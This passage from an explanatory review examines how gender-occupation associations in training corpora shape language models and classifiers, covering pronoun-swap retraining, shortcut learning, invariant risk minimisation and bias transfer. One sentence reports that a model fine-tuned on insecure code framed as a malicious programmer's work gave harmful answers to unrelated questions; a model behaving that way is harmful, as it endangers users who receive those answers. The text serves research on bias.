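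In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For construction occupations, about 87% of the gendered words were male on average. Women were also rarer in Dolma than in US labour statistics.

The model's own text followed the same pattern. The share of female words for an occupation in Dolma correlated strongly with its share in the model's continuations, whatever the type of prompt. To measure amplification, Thaler and colleagues subtracted the first share from the second and averaged the result over all occupations:

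Amplification = average over occupations of (women's share in model text − women's share in corpus)

The result was −8.5 percentage points, so women were even rarer in the model's text than in the corpus. This amplification measure tracks the overall level of women's share, which the correlation misses because it reflects the order of the occupations. A model that lowered women's share by 8.5 points in every occupation would still correlate perfectly with the corpus.

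Instruction tuning affected the level much more than the order. The OLMo developers had fine-tuned one version of the model on examples of instructions and responses (SFT), and trained another further on preferences between responses (Instruct). In both, women's share was on average higher than in Dolma:

| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
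| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social sciences | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The numbers are percentage-point differences from Dolma. In the Instruct version, women were the majority in most occupations, but their share rose least in repair and construction, where it was already low. The correlation with the corpus fell to moderate or low.

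Some of this shift might come from the prompts instead of the tuning. The base model continued sentences, whereas the tuned models answered requests, such as to describe a good candidate for a job. Differences in wording within each format explained less than 3% of the variation in each of the three models, but no model received both formats.

The overall share of female characters also varies between generations of the same model family. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's characters were female more often than labour statistics would suggest, even before instruction tuning. The manual trades had among the highest shares of male characters in both generations.

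### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

One would expect a strong correlation if the model had learned from the sentences that Thaler and colleagues counted, but the correlation would look the same if it had learned the association from other patterns in the text. The division of jobs between men and women affects much more of the text than the words next to a job title. It also affects the first names of plumbers, the jobs that writers mention together, and the hobbies and clothes they describe, and the model could have learned the association from any of these.

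The gender associations of a model that was not trained on Dolma would probably correlate with Dolma's too, if the model's own corpus described the same society. Belem and colleagues rely on this kind of similarity when they use word counts from the Pile, a public corpus, to test models trained on different text. The gender balance of occupations presumably also correlates with the model's output, although nobody trained the model on labour statistics. The correlation therefore cannot separate the influence of particular words in the corpus from the influence of the society it describes.

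Comparing models pre-trained on different texts, such as BERT models trained on Wikipedia or on Common Crawl, helps only a little, because the corpora differ in far more than their use of pronouns. A better test is to change only the pronouns in the training text.

### Swapping pronouns and retraining

Biderman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Pythia, the model family they had built. They swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pre-training and found that gender bias decreased. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a general recipe for such experiments and applied it to the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate points of training, and the training text in its original order. The steps are:

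1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint.
2. Search the text that the model processed just before that checkpoint for documents that might have caused the behaviour.
3. Edit those documents, return to the previous checkpoint and train the model again on the edited text, with the same settings and order of documents.
4. Compare the result with models retrained on the original text.

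The last step needs several runs of each kind. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even two runs on identical text gave different results, which they attribute to how the computation is spread across processors. The comparison also accounts for regression to the mean. If researchers select questions because the model showed a bias on them, part of that bias will be chance, so it would probably shrink in any new run.

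The questions came from WinoBias, a test that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. It contains 783 pairs of sentences, and each sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun. One example is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", which is paired with the same sentence using "he". The model has to decide who the pronoun refers to. The sensible answer is the developer in both versions, since the designer is unlikely to dislike their own design. Most developers are men, so the version with "he" fits the stereotype and the one with "she" goes against it. The measure of bias is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its accuracy on those that go against it.

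Nadkarni and colleagues selected pairs in which the model answered the stereotypical version correctly and the other version incorrectly. For male-majority professions, they then changed every male pronoun to a female one in all documents that mentioned an affected profession. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse for female-majority professions. They used a grammatical parser to decide whether "his" should become "her" or "hers", but did not check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the profession.

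| Experiment | Sentence pairs | Training steps repeated | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, male professions | 82 | 5,500–6,000 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B, female professions | 91 | 5,500–6,000 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B, male professions | 29 | 2,000–2,150 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B, female professions | 18 | 2,000–2,150 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap shrank in all four experiments. The smaller model started with a larger gap, which also shrank more. The results for the larger model are less precise, because one sentence pair out of 18 or 29 changes an accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Even so, changing fewer than one token in a hundred over a short stretch of training weakened the stereotype, although the labour market did not change. The pronouns in the corpus are therefore a cause of the association, not just another reflection of society.

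#### Could the overall number of pronouns explain it?

Turning "he" into "she" in a tenth of the documents also makes "she" more common in general. One might suspect that the model simply became more inclined towards "she", without learning anything about developers. The arithmetic of PMI makes this unlikely. If a model chose between professions a and b according to their co-occurrence with "she", its odds would be

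log [P(a | she) / P(b | she)] = log [count(a) / count(b)] + PMI(a, she) − PMI(b, she)

The overall frequency of "she" doesn't appear in this formula. Subtracting the same expression for "he" removes the frequencies of the professions too, and leaves

δ(a) − δ(b)

where δ is the gender score from the previous section. In the invented corpus there, "librarian" scored 1.10 and "plumber" −1.10. Changing the pronoun from "he" to "she" would therefore multiply the odds of "librarian" over "plumber" by e^2.20, or nine. A general shift towards "she" would not affect this number.

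A model that sees more examples of "she" might become better at understanding sentences that contain it. This explanation seems less likely for the experiments in the other direction, because "he" was already common.

#### How much of the original bias did pronouns cause?

The experiment shows that pronouns can change the association, but not how much of the original association they produced. The swap replaces the stereotypical evidence with evidence for the opposite, so developers who appeared mostly with "he" now appear only with "she". Even if the swap halved the gap, pronouns would not necessarily have caused half of it. Removing or balancing the pronouns would come closer to measuring how much they contributed.

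The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 steps of unedited text before the 150 steps of edited text, so the edited text made up only about 7% of its training up to that point. Both models were also at an early stage of training, and Nadkarni and colleagues caution that finished models may respond differently.

### Facts that survive without co-occurrence

Another experiment in the same study removed co-occurrences instead of reversing them, and used facts instead of stereotypes. Nadkarni and colleagues selected facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of a country. The model had to answer correctly for the first time at the chosen checkpoint and still be correct at a later one. In the stretch of training text before the chosen checkpoint, they replaced documents that contained both parts of the fact, for example "France" and "Paris", with unrelated documents, almost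 always of exactly the same length.

This replaced between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and stage of training, and the retrained models got fewer of the facts right. But their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of question. If the models had learned the facts only from those co-occurrences, their accuracy should have fallen to the baseline.

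The models had been trained on plenty of earlier text, but even if it contained "France" and "Paris" together many times, that can't be the whole explanation. Replacing all documents that mentioned either "France" or "Paris" did lower accuracy to the baseline, even though the earlier text was the same. Documents that mentioned only one of the two must therefore have contributed something. This much larger intervention replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, which could have damaged the models in general, but their accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

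The researchers suggest that documents that mention only Paris might help by connecting it to other words that are connected to France. Another possibility they suggest is co-occurrences of similar words. This would resemble what Karkada and colleagues found in word vectors, where the months kept their order without ever appearing together.

Co-occurrence is also a crude way of finding relevant text. The researchers had GPT-5 read samples of the documents and found that most of those with both terms were on the right topic, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

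The opposite intervention, moving documents with both terms from later in training to earlier, also had a limited effect. It helped the models learn some of the facts sooner, but never all of them. Similarly, deleting co-occurrences with pronouns would probably weaken a gender stereotype without removing it, as the results on word vectors also suggest.

### Models that depart from the counts

A model's choice between "he" and "she" need not follow the word counts. Belem and colleagues found this with sentences that ChatGPT wrote without gendered words. They applied the same test, UnStereoEval, to WinoBias and a similar set, Winogender, keeping only sentences in which every word had a gender score between −0.65 and 0.65. This left 409 of 1,586 WinoBias sentences and 107 of 240 Winogender sentences. Most models again clearly preferred one pronoun in most cases.

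The preferences depended on the kind of sentence. The following figures show the percentage of sentences in which a model clearly favoured "she" minus the percentage in which it clearly favoured "he":

| Model | Short sentences by ChatGPT | Filtered WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | +48 | −72 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 |
| Mixtral | −52 | −63 |

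All the models favoured "he" in WinoBias, but OLMo, MPT and Pythia favoured "she" in the other sentences. A built-in preference for one pronoun therefore can't explain the results any better than the word scores can.

One possible reason is that the filter tests only the most strongly gendered word in each sentence. A sentence with five words that each lean slightly towards "he" passes, but together those words may lead a model to favour "he". WinoBias sentences may be especially prone to this because they always mention two professions. In Winogender, which is also about professions, the strict filter made 19 of the 21 main models more neutral, by up to 12 percentage points, as one would expect if word associations mattered. In the short sentences from ChatGPT, however, the filter never changed the share of neutral sentences by more than 1.4 points, so hidden associations of this kind probably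 explain little there.

A comparison of Pythia models suggests that some preferences are close to arbitrary. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia both on the full Pile and on a version without duplicate documents. In the short sentences, removing the duplicates changed the share of neutral sentences by −17 to +7 points, with no pattern across sizes. The largest model's lead for "she" grew from 21 to 49 points. Such changes are hard to attribute to a particular fact about how the Pile describes men and women.

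#### Gender in speech translation

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested the link to training data word by word. They studied models that translate English speech into Spanish, French or Italian, where the speaker's gender often affects the form of a word. When an English speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation needs either "diventata", if the speaker is a woman, or "diventato", if he is a man. The researchers chose models trained on a single public dataset, which allowed them to count both forms of each word:

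Prevalence of feminine form = count(feminine) / [count(feminine) + count(masculine)]

On average, 68% to 71% of the occurrences were masculine. The main model produced hundreds of feminine forms, and 86% to 92% of them, depending on the language, were of words whose masculine form was more common. It would have produced almost no feminine forms if it had always used the more common form of each word.

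Differences in the counts from word to word also had little effect on the model's choices. Across the three languages combined, the masculine form was more common in the training data in 1,043 cases, and the model chose the feminine in 42% of them. The feminine form was more common in 109 cases, and the model chose it in 53% of them. A model that always chose the more common form would have chosen the feminine in 0% of the first group and 100% of the second.

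The model had access to the speaker's voice, which makes this result less surprising. It chose the correct gendered form for 77% to 81% of feminine words and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. Masking a small part of the recording often changed the gender it chose. The most influential parts often coincided with the word "I", which in speech carries the sound of that voice. A translator should ignore a word's usual gender if the voice provides better evidence, even though a voice is not a reliable guide to every speaker's gender.

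Conti and colleagues tested what the model would do without the voice by replacing its internal representation of the audio with zeros. It then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, relative to feminine ones, which is higher than their share in the training data. In one example, it gave "diventato" a probability of 85% relative to the feminine "diventata", though "diventato" made up 57% of the two words' occurrences in the data. With the audio restored, it gave "diventata" 99%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general preference for masculine forms rather than the usual gender of each word.

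Conformer models, which have a different design, preferred masculine forms less strongly without the audio, at 63% to 64%. This is below the share of masculine forms in the training data, so training on unbalanced text does not always amplify the imbalance. The Conformers were also much worse at using the voice and chose the correct form for only 39% to 50% of feminine words. Their final choices correlated more strongly with their preferences without audio (0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the main model).

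### Reconciling the counts with the experiments

These results are compatible if a learned association matters most when a model fails to use better evidence. The speech models relied on their default preference to the extent that they didn't use the voice. In WinoBias, the better evidence is the meaning of the sentence. Nadkarni and colleagues selected pairs in which the model had got one version wrong, so it had not used the meaning reliably, and changing its associations had the best chance of changing its answer. A more capable model might have learned the same association but rarely show it on this test.

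The tests also compare different things. Nadkarni and colleagues give the model a pronoun and ask which of two professions it belongs to, so any general preference for "he" or "she" cancels out. Belem and colleagues compare the two pronouns in an otherwise identical sentence, so a general preference counts in full. Conti and colleagues similarly compare two forms of the same word. Both the pronoun swap and the stable position of the manual trades suggest that the corpus has a fairly predictable influence on which professions a model associates more strongly with women. Its influence on the choice between "he" and "she" in a given sentence is much harder to predict, and can change with the sentence type, removal of duplicates or instruction tuning.

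For a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, the comparison between professions matters more, because the biography already contains the pronoun and the classifier has to choose among occupations. A general preference for "he" would not by itself make "surgeon" more likely than "nurse", but a stronger association of "he" with surgeons than with nurses could.

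## Why would a classifier rely on an association that is not about its task?

A classifier is likely to use an association from pre-training when the attribute involved, such as gender, is easy to read from the model's representations and also helps the classifier fit its labelled data. Pre-training largely determines how easy the attribute is to read, while the labelled examples determine whether it helps.

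### An example with two features

Suppose that every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. Let o be 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and let g be 1 for men and −1 for women. A pre-trained model represents each biography by just two numbers, a × o and b × g, where a is the strength with which it encodes occupation and b the strength with which it encodes gender. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

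score = w₁ × a × o + w₂ × b × g

A positive score means "professor" and a negative one "nurse". If the classifier has to output exactly 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, all the training examples impose the same requirement, because o and g are always equal:

w₁a + w₂b = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. One uses only occupation (w₂ = 0), another uses only gender (w₁ = 0), and both label every training example correctly. The data therefore can't settle the matter, and the choice depends on how training works. The usual method starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adds a multiple of some example's representation. Here every representation is (a, b) or its negative, so the weights always keep the ratio a to b. Training ends at

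w₁ = a / (a² + b²),  w₂ = b / (a² + b²)

which is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest w₁² + w₂². Occupation then contributes a²/(a² + b²) of a training example's score and gender contributes b²/(a² + b²). The strengths are squared because a strongly encoded feature gets a larger weight and also a larger number for that weight to multiply.

With a = 1 and b = 2, occupation contributes 0.2 and gender 0.8. A female professor scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier labels her a nurse. With a = 2 and b = 1, she scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier correctly labels her a professor. The labelled data are the same in both cases, and so is the accuracy on any test set without female professors or male nurses.

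Now suppose the training data contain all four combinations of gender and occupation in equal numbers. The female professors add a second requirement, w₁a − w₂b = 1. Subtracting it from the first gives w₂b = 0, so the gender weight must be zero, no matter how strongly the model encodes gender.

Strictly, one female professor would be enough to add that requirement, but in practice the proportions matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) examines the same two features when a share α of the examples follow the majority pattern. In the notation used here, the condition for the shortcut to dominate is

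b(2α − 1) > a

The two sides are proportional to the first adjustments that training makes to the two weights. With a = 1 and b = 2, the weight on gender gets the larger adjustment if more than 75% of people have the typical gender for their occupation. With balanced data, α is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so the condition never holds.

### What the example leaves out

Unlike this illustration, real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many of which vary for reasons unrelated to the task. A classifier can therefore also deal with exceptions by memorising them.

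In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. One input predicted the label perfectly. A second was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier labelled every training example correctly. On new data in which the larger input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it was right in fewer than 40% of cases. It had relied on the larger input for most of the training examples and used the noise to fit the hundred or so where that input disagreed with the label, which takes smaller weights than using the perfect input. A few female professors in a training set might therefore do little to help a classifier label other female professors correctly.

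Puli and colleagues attribute the result to standard training maximising the smallest margin, where a margin is how far an example's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. To fix this, they propose a loss function that encourages equal margins on all examples. But margins seem to be only part of the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows mathematically that, in linear networks, a shortcut can still dominate when margins are controlled. In this analysis, features that distinguish large groups of examples are learned faster and keep more influence after training, provided that examples within each group vary.

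The example also treats occupation and gender as separate numbers. In a real model they may overlap, for instance if the representation of nursing vocabulary is closer to "she" than to "he". A classifier trained on balanced data would then need a gender weight that cancels the overlap, rather than a weight of zero. Without such data, it would use some gender information even if it relied only on the occupation number.

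Most language models also have many nonlinear layers, which can increase their reliance on features that are easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They trained networks on two noisy features, one that indicated the label 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the larger feature more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively unbiased. The linear classifier in the worked example follows the stronger feature because its data leave the choice of weights open, whereas the features in these experiments disagreed often enough for the data to determine the best weights.

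Whether a classifier relies on such an association also depends on the training algorithm and the amount of data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two algorithms on images of digits with an added pixel that reveals the label during training. Stochastic gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated. Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features at more even rates, did better when the pixel was bright. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the better predictions to justify the added complexity. More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut, but it can also lead the network to learn a complex one that is equally unreliable.

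### Which features do pre-trained models prefer?

Measuring the strengths a and b is harder than making up values for them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how extractable a feature is by its minimum description length. They trained a classifier to detect the feature from more and more examples, and added up its prediction errors on each new batch, expressed in bits. A feature that the classifier detects accurately after a few examples has a short description length. The target's relative extractability is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature, which determines the label.

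In their first experiment, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. Most training sequences had both the 2 and the target feature or neither, and the researchers varied how many had only the 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training sequences had only the 2. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers match, the network still made errors even when a large share of the training sequences had only the 2.

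They then fine-tuned pre-trained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence begins with certain words, such as "often". For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data with which a model reached near-perfect performance. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to the spurious feature, with a correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples, like the classifier with a = 2 and b = 1.

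Lovering and colleagues point out that their results do not establish causation, since they never changed a feature's extractability to see whether the model's choice changed with it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) provides evidence that pre-training shapes the preference. It fine-tunes versions of RoBERTa on data that fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, and finds that the model prefers linguistic rules only after abundant pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the preference for extractable features also appears when models are fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples.

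These models are old, but recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as which continent each place is in, and assigned each continent a random animal. They fine-tuned the model on examples such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents, and then tested it on places left out of the examples. A model that outputs "crab" for Munich must have used what it had already learned about Munich's location.

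Before fine-tuning the model, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the continent from the model's representation of the place name. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the held-back cases at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's ability to state the original fact predicted success less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe also helped predict mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the answer corresponding to that animal was among the probe's top three more often than among the original model's top three.

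This experiment shows that fine-tuning more readily uses information that is linearly readable beforehand. Only one attribute predicts the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of two competing attributes a model would use. Merullo and colleagues had found that factual relations become linear once their subjects and objects co-occur often enough in pre-training text. Together, the two studies suggest how word counts in that text could affect a classifier's behaviour, although neither tested the whole process.

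Individual words are especially easy features for a model to use. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses descriptions that share most of their words but differ in an object, attribute or relation, and finds that the shared words still mislead the upper layers of large models. Larger models can also learn such cues from their training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned, for instance, to omit the usual introductory sentence before their code when a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

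### Three ways a shortcut can arise

The worked example takes the link between gender and occupation in the labelled data as given. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three causal structures that can create such a link:

| Structure | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | label → shortcut |
| Confounding | label ← hidden cause → shortcut |
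| Selection bias | label → inclusion in the data ← shortcut |

If a hospital's website ended every physician's biography with an invitation to book an appointment, the invitation would be a label-generated feature. It would appear because the person is a physician, but it isn't what makes them one.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the label and the shortcut. In the biographies, gender influences both pronouns and occupations. The way people compile a dataset can also be a confounder, as Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Their example is a dataset of insecure code that its creators generated in the persona of a malicious programmer. A model fine-tuned on it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but this did not happen when the creators presented the insecure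 code as educational material.

Selection bias can make a shortcut predict the label even when the two have no causal connection outside the dataset. For example, if the people who collected the data left out female professors, every professor in the dataset is male, and a classifier can use gender to help predict occupation.

Grunenwald and colleagues created all three kinds of shortcut in three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For label-generated features, they inserted a neutral word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before every word like "the" or "of". For confounding, a hidden variable altered some labels and determined the inserted word. For selection bias, they only chose which texts to keep, for example mostly long descriptions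 of romances and mostly short ones of thrillers.

The classifier was a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with one trainable linear layer. DistilBERT turns each text into 768 numbers, and training sets only the weights on those numbers, much as in the worked example.

### Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the examples and minimises the average loss:

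ERM: minimise (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's score for text i, yᵢ is the label and ℓ measures the error. Any feature that lowers this average is useful, regardless of why it is linked to the label.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps examples from different sources apart. It looks for a classifier that is optimal in every source, or "environment", at once. The practical version adds a penalty:

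IRM: minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ × (dRᵉ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all of the classifier's scores and is fixed at 1. If the derivative isn't zero, scaling every score up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the classifier is too cautious or too confident there.

For a classifier that uses only an inserted word, the best score is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in an environment where the word agrees with a two-way label 90% of the time, and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in one where it agrees 70% of the time. No single weight can produce both scores, so a classifier that relies on the word incurs a penalty in at least one environment. A feature with the same link to the label in every environment need not cause any penalty.

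These were the agreement rates in the two training environments for label-generated features and selection bias. For confounding, the inserted word matched the hidden variable 99% and 90% of the time. Grunenwald and colleagues then reversed each shortcut in the test data. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each classifier labelled correctly, with ERM first and IRM second:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
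|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. ERM's 11.7% accuracy on book reviews is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that classifier must have mostly followed the inserted word. On ordinary validation data, where the shortcuts still held, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it did not use information that was helpful for those examples. Whether IRM is worth that loss depends on how likely the shortcut is to fail in use, and complete reversal is an extreme case.

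ERM relied much more on a shortcut when some of the training labels were wrong. With label-generated features in the book reviews, its accuracy after the association was reversed was 41.2% when the training labels were clean and 6.1% when a quarter of them were wrong. IRM's accuracy stayed at about 67%. Wrong labels make the content of a review less useful for fitting the training data, but the inserted word remains as useful as before.

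#### Gender and professions

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested gender in the Bias in Bios biographies. They formed ten pairs of one mostly male and one mostly female profession, and resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the majority gender of their profession. Everyone in the test data had the minority gender. Classifiers trained with ERM labelled 43.35% of these people correctly on average, compared with 78.78% for those trained with IRM, and IRM did better in every pair.

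The results also depended on how similar the professions were, which the researchers measured by comparing the average DistilBERT representations of their biographies. For the five closest pairs, accuracy rose from 28.3% with ERM to 72.3% with IRM. For the five most distant pairs, it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. ERM's accuracy was only 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals, compared with 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. This fits the worked example, in which similar professions correspond to a small a, but only loosely. ERM's accuracy was just 47.1% for DJs and nurses, who should be easy to tell apart.

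These figures are not estimates of how much an ordinary occupation classifier uses gender, because the researchers deliberately made the gender link very strong. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, since job-related vocabulary would otherwise have been too good a predictor. In a supplementary test with six professions, which they ran only once, ERM still labelled 70.6% of people correctly after the reversal, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. The classifier inherited its information about gender from the frozen DistilBERT, but it learned to use that information by training on the resampled biographies.

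#### Names that already carry meaning

A shortcut word can also have associations from pre-training that are relevant to the task, unlike an inserted "moon", which presumably has little to do with whether a book review is helpful. To study this, Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman usually accompanied positive opinions and Adam Sandler negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the actor's name appeared with its usual opinion and 57.4% when it appeared with the opposite one. With a strong penalty (λ = 100), IRM's accuracy was 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively.

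The penalty made the differences smaller, but it reversed one association and left much of the other in place. Inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews now raised the classifier's accuracy on them by 5.1 points, while inserting Freeman's name into negative reviews still lowered accuracy on those by 14.8 points. The researchers suggest that the two names may have associations of different strengths in DistilBERT, so a single penalty can't remove both at the same rate.

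#### When invariance fails

IRM can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength differs between environments. If all the professors were men and all the nurses women in both environments, IRM would have no more basis than ERM for using occupation instead of gender. It would also treat a stable link between women and nursing as part of the task, even if using that link were unfair to male nurses. In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, a small difference between environments was often enough for IRM to help, and larger differences tended to help more. But they had built those environments around a known shortcut. Earlier studies that they cite found little or no consistent benefit when the environments were naturally occurring, such as different genres of text.

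Freezing DistilBERT also fixed how strongly it encoded each feature. Fine-tuning the whole model can change the representation as well as the weights applied to it, so a and b in the worked example could change too.

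## Does a pre-trained model's bias survive fine-tuning?

When a developer fine-tunes a whole pre-trained model, the labelled examples can overwrite an association from pre-training, strengthen it or leave it alone.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that such associations survive fine-tuning. The hypothesis links upstream bias (a biased association in the pre-trained model itself) with downstream bias (a difference in how the finished classifier treats groups). In its strong form, stereotypes in the pre-trained model carry over into the classifier's decisions, so changing the upstream bias should change the downstream bias. In its weaker form, the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm that the classifier does. Even the weaker form makes pre-training the main cause, so one can reject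 both forms and still think that pre-training contributes to the harm.

### Altering the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two tasks with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. In the first, the model predicted people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, with the pronouns removed. In the second, it labeled almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, where "toxic" means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion.

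They measured downstream bias on the biographies with a ratio of true-positive rates instead of a difference:

TPR ratio(y) = TPR(she, y) / TPR(he, y)

For the comments, the researchers used 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". For each term, they compared how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing it with how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments in general.

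To measure upstream bias towards an occupation y, they used sentences such as "she is a nurse":

Upstream bias(y) = log [P(she, y) / P(she, hidden)] − log [P(he, y) / P(he, hidden)]

The occupation is hidden by masking it, which corrects for how probable the sentence is with that pronoun regardless of the occupation. The result resembles the gender score δ but uses the model's probabilities instead of word counts. For the identity terms, the researchers had RoBERTa complete sentences about members of each group and measured how negative its 20 most likely words were.

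They then altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pre-training, or added random noise to its word embeddings. They also applied a debiasing method called SentDebias, which estimates the directions v in which gendered words differ and subtracts a word's components along them from its embedding h:

h_new = h − γ × Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

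With γ = 1, the method removes these components completely. The researchers went as far as γ = 50. The table shows how closely the biases after each change correlated with those of the unmodified model, across the occupations or identity terms:

| Change to RoBERTa | Biographies, upstream | Biographies, downstream | Comments, upstream | Comments, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
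| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Debiasing (γ = 50) | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

Randomising the model's weights removed the upstream pattern, but the biography classifier's downstream pattern stayed almost the same. The sizes of its gaps also hardly changed, which a correlation alone can't show because it would be the same if all the gaps shrank in proportion. However strongly the researchers debiased the embeddings, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was male rather than female.

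The results on the comments fit the hypothesis a little better. Noise or random weights modestly lowered the median bias, though not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". This comparison is less reliable than the one on the biographies, because the classifier with random weights had an accuracy of only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained one. On the biographies, the accuracies were 80.4% and 86.3%.

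### How much the task data explain

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, since the same cultural patterns run through the pre-training text and the labelled data. To check, they fitted a regression across the different versions of the model:

log TPR ratio = β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she/her" biographies + constants

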